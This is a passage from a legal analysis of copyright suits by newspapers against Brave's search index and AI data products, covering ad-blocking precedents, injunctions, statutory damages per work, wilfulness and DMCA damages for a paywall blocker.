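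### Earlier disputes over advertising software

American courts have dealt more with software that adds ads than with software that removes them. In the early 2000s, the company Gator showed pop-up ads over other companies' websites. A group of publishers including the Times sued, and in 2002 a federal judge in Virginia temporarily ordered Gator to stop showing the ads over their sites. The parties settled the next year. The judge's short order gave little reasoning, so the newspapers can cite the result but will find little in it about unjust enrichment.

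Brave has a more useful precedent in *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU* (2005). WhenU's software ran on users' computers and showed pop-up ads, often for competitors, when they visited certain websites. The Second Circuit rejected a contact lens seller's trademark claim, partly because the ads appeared in separate windows and did not change the seller's site. The trial judge had also found that the seller was unlikely to prove the pop-ups infringed its copyright.

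Brave's new-tab ads are even more separate from the newspapers' pages than WhenU's windows were from the seller's website. But Brave removes ads from the newspapers' pages, whereas WhenU left the seller's website unchanged. The WhenU case also did not concern unjust enrichment. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a company that blocks a website's ads must hand over what it earns from selling other ads.

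### The German cases against Eyeo

German courts have examined ad blocking more closely, in a long dispute between the publisher Axel Springer and Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. Eyeo kept a whitelist of ads that met its standards and charged large companies to be on it, but it did not sell ads to replace the ones it blocked. Fortune (2016) reported that Eyeo sought as much as 30% of the revenue from some whitelisted ads, although Eyeo said that 90% of the publishers it worked with paid nothing.

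In June 2016 an appeals court in Cologne held that ad blocking was legal but that Eyeo could not charge Axel Springer to let its ads through, according to Fortune (2016). In April 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, overturned the part against Eyeo, holding that neither the blocking nor the paid whitelist was unfair competition. The court reasoned that users decided for themselves whether to install the software, and that publishers could protect themselves by shutting out readers who blocked ads.

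In New York, Brave could use the same reasoning about choice. The German ruling helps Brave less on the question of revenue, because Eyeo charged for letting ads through, while Brave sells ads that compete with the publishers' own. But Eyeo's income was more closely tied to publishers than Brave's is, since Eyeo was paid when ads appeared on their pages, and the court still let it keep the money.

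Axel Springer then brought a copyright claim, arguing that the code of its web pages is a computer program and that Adblock Plus unlawfully alters it in the reader's browser. Courts in Hamburg rejected the argument in 2022 and 2023. On 31 July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice set aside much of the 2023 decision and sent the case back. It said the Hamburg appeals court had not examined closely enough what code the browser produces from a web page, whether copyright protects that code, and whether the ad blocker changes it. The ruling allowed the copyright claim to continue but did not make ad blocking illegal.

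The German dispute therefore offers little support for the fifth count as the newspapers have written it. Axel Springer lost its argument about unfair business methods, and its surviving claim is about changes to copyrighted code. If the newspapers used that theory to show that Brave wrongly interferes with their pages, they would be making a copyright argument, and they have promised that this count does not need one.

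## What the newspapers could recover

The newspapers want damages, an injunction and Brave's advertising revenue. News coverage does not itemise the damages, but the New York Times's suit against Perplexity is a reasonable guide. In that suit, the Times asked for statutory damages, actual damages, Perplexity's profits and a permanent injunction, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025).

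A copyright owner must choose between statutory damages, which fall within a range the law fixes for each work, and its own losses plus any further profits the infringer made. The newspapers can wait until just before final judgment to choose.

### What an injunction would require of Brave

Even if the newspapers prove infringement, they can get an injunction only if they also show that they face harm that money cannot repair. The judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. This test comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, and the Second Circuit also applies it to copyright.

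Brave could argue that money would be enough to compensate the newspapers, because they already sell licences to AI companies. The newspapers could reply that nobody can reliably count the subscriptions they lose, and that Brave might be unable to pay a large judgment.

A narrow order might limit how much of each article Brave can send to API customers. A broader one might make Brave remove the newspapers' text, which would require it to stop crawling their sites and delete the stored pages and any excerpts or summaries saved from them. Brave reportedly removed News Corp's sites from its results in 2025, so excluding a publisher by web address seems practical. But removing a site from results does not necessarily delete the stored copies.

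The newspapers are suing over roughly 12 million works, which would be about 0.03% of the Brave Index's 40 billion pages even if Brave had one page for each. Losing those pages would hurt Brave disproportionately, since people search for recent news far more often than for most pages.

Copies on other websites would be harder to find. If a forum user pasted the Tribune's bus-fare story into a post, blocking the Tribune's address would not remove that copy. Brave could compare short runs of words in its stored pages with articles the newspapers supplied, and remove close matches. It would have to repeat the comparison as new articles came out, and decide what to do with pages that lawfully quote a paragraph.

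An order against Brave would not normally require Anthropic or Cohere to delete text they had already received. Brave also could not remove an article's influence from a model that another company had trained.

Section 503 of the Copyright Act also lets a court order an infringer to destroy unlawful copies. The Times asked for such an order in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, but reports on the Brave complaints do not appear to mention a similar request. In the California case, News Corp wanted whole indexes destroyed, but a judge could order Brave to delete only the newspapers' pages.

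Brave has a duty to preserve evidence while the suits continue, so it should not delete everything yet. It could remove the newspapers' pages from its live products and keep a separate copy for the court.

### Actual losses and Brave's profits

The newspapers could measure their losses by the licence fee that Brave should have paid. In *Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the Second Circuit allowed a designer to seek a reasonable fee for the use of his eyewear in an advertisement. It based the fee on market value, so the newspapers could not set the amount themselves. Their deals with large AI companies would be relevant, but Brave could argue that a smaller company reselling search results would have paid much less.

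To claim Brave's profits, the newspapers would have to prove revenue connected to the infringement. Brave could then deduct its costs and show how much of the revenue did not come from the infringement.

Suppose the Search API earned $20 million and the newspapers' articles accounted for 0.5% of its value to customers. Their share would be $100,000 before costs. Both figures are invented, and the real share might be much larger if AI companies chose Brave for its news coverage. Still, dividing the revenue of a 40-billion-page index among publishers could leave each one with very little, whereas statutory damages do not require that calculation.

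### Statutory damages and registration dates

A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Novaknown reports that the Times cites the $150,000 maximum "per article", and 中财网 reported that News Corp sought up to $150,000 per infringement. However, the law sets the range per work, and whether an article counts as a work is in dispute. The Tribune would get one award for the bus-fare story even if Brave sent it to 10,000 customers.

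A copyright owner can usually get statutory damages and legal fees only if it registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of first publication.

News publishers depend heavily on that exception because a crawler may copy a story within minutes. If the Tribune published the bus-fare story on 3 March and Brave copied it that afternoon, the Tribune could still qualify by registering the story in May. If the Tribune registered it in July, it could claim only its losses and Brave's profits from that copying.

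If Brave's first copy of a story does not qualify for statutory damages, its later copies of that story probably would not either. In *Troll v. Uneeda Doll* (2007), the Second Circuit held that an owner cannot get statutory damages for infringement that began before registration and continued afterwards. Whether each article on the newspapers' lists of registered works qualifies therefore depends on when it was registered, when it was published and when Brave first copied it. News coverage does not appear to give the registration dates.

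### Is one article one work?

Under the Copyright Act, "all the parts of a compilation" count as one work when a court calculates statutory damages. A compilation is a collection of material, such as an album of songs or an issue of a newspaper. Owning a separate copyright in each part does not necessarily entitle the owner to a separate award for each.

The table shows why the unit matters. It assumes that Brave infringed every work and that every work is eligible for statutory damages, which the newspapers have not proved.

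| Unit | Number | Minimum, at $750 | Ordinary maximum, at $30,000 | Wilful maximum, at $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily News publishers' issues | 32,500 | $24 million | $975 million | $4.9 billion |
| Daily News publishers' articles | 2 million | $1.5 billion | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| Works listed by the Times | 10 million | $7.5 billion | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The Times's total could also shrink drastically. Ninety-five years of a daily newspaper, about as far back as copyright in old issues can reach, is some 35,000 issues. At $750 each, the minimum would be $26 million. (This leaves out Wirecutter and The Athletic, which do not fit neatly into newspaper issues.)

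The leading New York precedent is *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010). Two songwriters had released albums called *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*, and the defendants sold digital copies of the albums and of individual songs without permission. The Second Circuit allowed one award per album, even though the songwriters had registered some of the songs separately. The court considered whether the copyright owners had issued the songs separately or as a unit, regardless of how the infringers sold them.

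Brave can argue that a newspaper issue is like an album, especially since the Daily News publishers list their registrations by issue. The Search API delivers articles one at a time, but under *Bryant* that would not help the newspapers.

But the newspapers also publish articles individually. Each online story has its own address, and a reader can open it without seeing the rest of that day's paper. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had made available individually as well as on albums. This gives the newspapers a good argument for counting recent articles separately. The argument is weaker for old articles that appeared only in print, unless the newspapers later released them individually in an online archive.

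Brave could cite *UMG v. Grande* (2024), in which an appeals court in New Orleans counted albums rather than individual songs, even though the songs were also available separately. That ruling does not bind the New York court, and the Supreme Court's later decision in *Cox* has undermined its finding of liability for contributory infringement.

The gap between the two counts also depends on how many articles the newspapers can prove Brave copied. The three papers average about 60 articles an issue. If they proved that Brave copied only one article from each issue, the two counts would be equal.

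### What would show that Brave acted wilfully

In New York, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the owner's rights. The Times has told the press that Brave ignored its repeated requests to stop, but in court it would need to produce those requests. They should show when Brave learned of the objection, which products and articles the Times complained about, and whether Brave replied.

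Even clear requests would not settle whether Brave infringed wilfully, because a company can receive a complaint and still honestly believe that its copying is fair use. In 2025 Brave asked a court to rule that its copying was lawful, which supports its claim of good faith, although it did so only after News Corp sent a warning letter. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), another appeals court rejected fair use for a copy shop's course packs but found that the infringement was not wilful, partly because the law was unsettled.

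Brave made that request before it launched LLM Context, so it would need to show another reasonable basis for believing that fair use covered that product's much longer excerpts.

Brave reportedly removed News Corp's sites after a complaint. If it could do that but kept copying from the Times after repeated requests, a jury might think it had deliberately ignored the Times's rights. Brave could answer that it removed the sites as a temporary precaution during a dispute, without accepting that the law required it.

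Emails between Brave's managers and engineers would probably be better evidence than any public statement. If they show that someone warned that LLM Context returned whole newspaper stories and Brave launched it anyway, they would be very damaging. A careful legal review before the launch would help Brave, but using it as a defence could force Brave to disclose advice it would normally keep confidential.

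A finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum award, but the jury could still choose a much lower figure. *Bryant* lists factors for setting the amount, including the infringer's state of mind, the profits it earned and expenses it saved, the owner's lost revenue, and the need to deter others. A court can also reduce an award severe enough to violate the Constitution.

### Damages for the paywall blocker

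The DMCA sets its own range of damages, from $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". These damages do not depend on when the newspapers registered their articles, but it is very hard to say how many acts or products Brave would have to pay for.

Suppose 10,000 people used the blocker and each opened 20 of the newspapers' articles. If the judge counted each person's copy of the blocker, the newspapers would recover at least $2 million. If the judge counted each article opened, they would recover at least $40 million. If the judge treated the blocker as a single product that Brave offered once, they would recover at most $2,500.

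In *Sony v. Filipiak* (2005), a California trial judge calculated damages per device, awarding about $6 million against a defendant who had sold about 7,200 products for getting around the PlayStation's copy protection. That method suits a tool sold to each customer, but Brave's paywall blocker is an optional setting in a free browser. Counting every installed copy would include many people who never switched it on. Counting opened articles would require records that Brave may not keep, and would be easier to justify if Brave itself, rather than its users, had circumvented the paywalls.

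### Brave's revenue and the Anthropic settlement

The newspapers estimate Brave's annual revenue at $100 million or more. The $24 million minimum for the Daily News publishers' issues would be roughly a quarter of that. The $1.5 billion minimum for their articles would be about 15 years' revenue, which Brave almost certainly could not pay from its income.

Anthropic happens to have agreed to pay the same amount, $1.5 billion, to authors and publishers in 2025 to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. At that rate, the Daily News publishers would receive about $98 million counting by issue, or $6 billion counting by article.

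These figures are useful mainly for showing scale, because Brave has lost no ruling comparable to those Anthropic faced. The judge had already ruled against Anthropic over its library of pirated books and let the authors sue as a class, with a trial on the pirated copies only months away.

The parties in *Bartz* also faced less uncertainty about the number of works. Each listed book counted once, and the settlement excluded books that did not meet its registration requirements. Anthropic, which investors had just valued at $183 billion, could afford far more than Brave can.

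### How the figures affect a settlement

Even a modest chance of an award in the billions gives Brave a reason to settle. But the newspapers cannot collect money that Brave does not have, so the largest totals greatly overstate what a settlement could be worth to them. They might prefer ongoing licence payments, or a commitment from Brave to stop using their articles, to a judgment that bankrupts the company.

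If the judge ruled early that damages should be counted by issue, Brave could more easily risk a trial. If the judge chose to count by article, the newspapers could demand more, though they would still have to prove which articles Brave copied and when they registered them. The judge can also order the loser of the copyright claims to pay the winner's legal fees, which adds some risk for both sides.

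Each side must also consider disputes with other companies. The newspapers could lose on fair use and give other AI suppliers a helpful precedent. Brave's index contains pages from a huge number of publishers, and agreeing to pay these four newspapers could encourage others to ask for payment.
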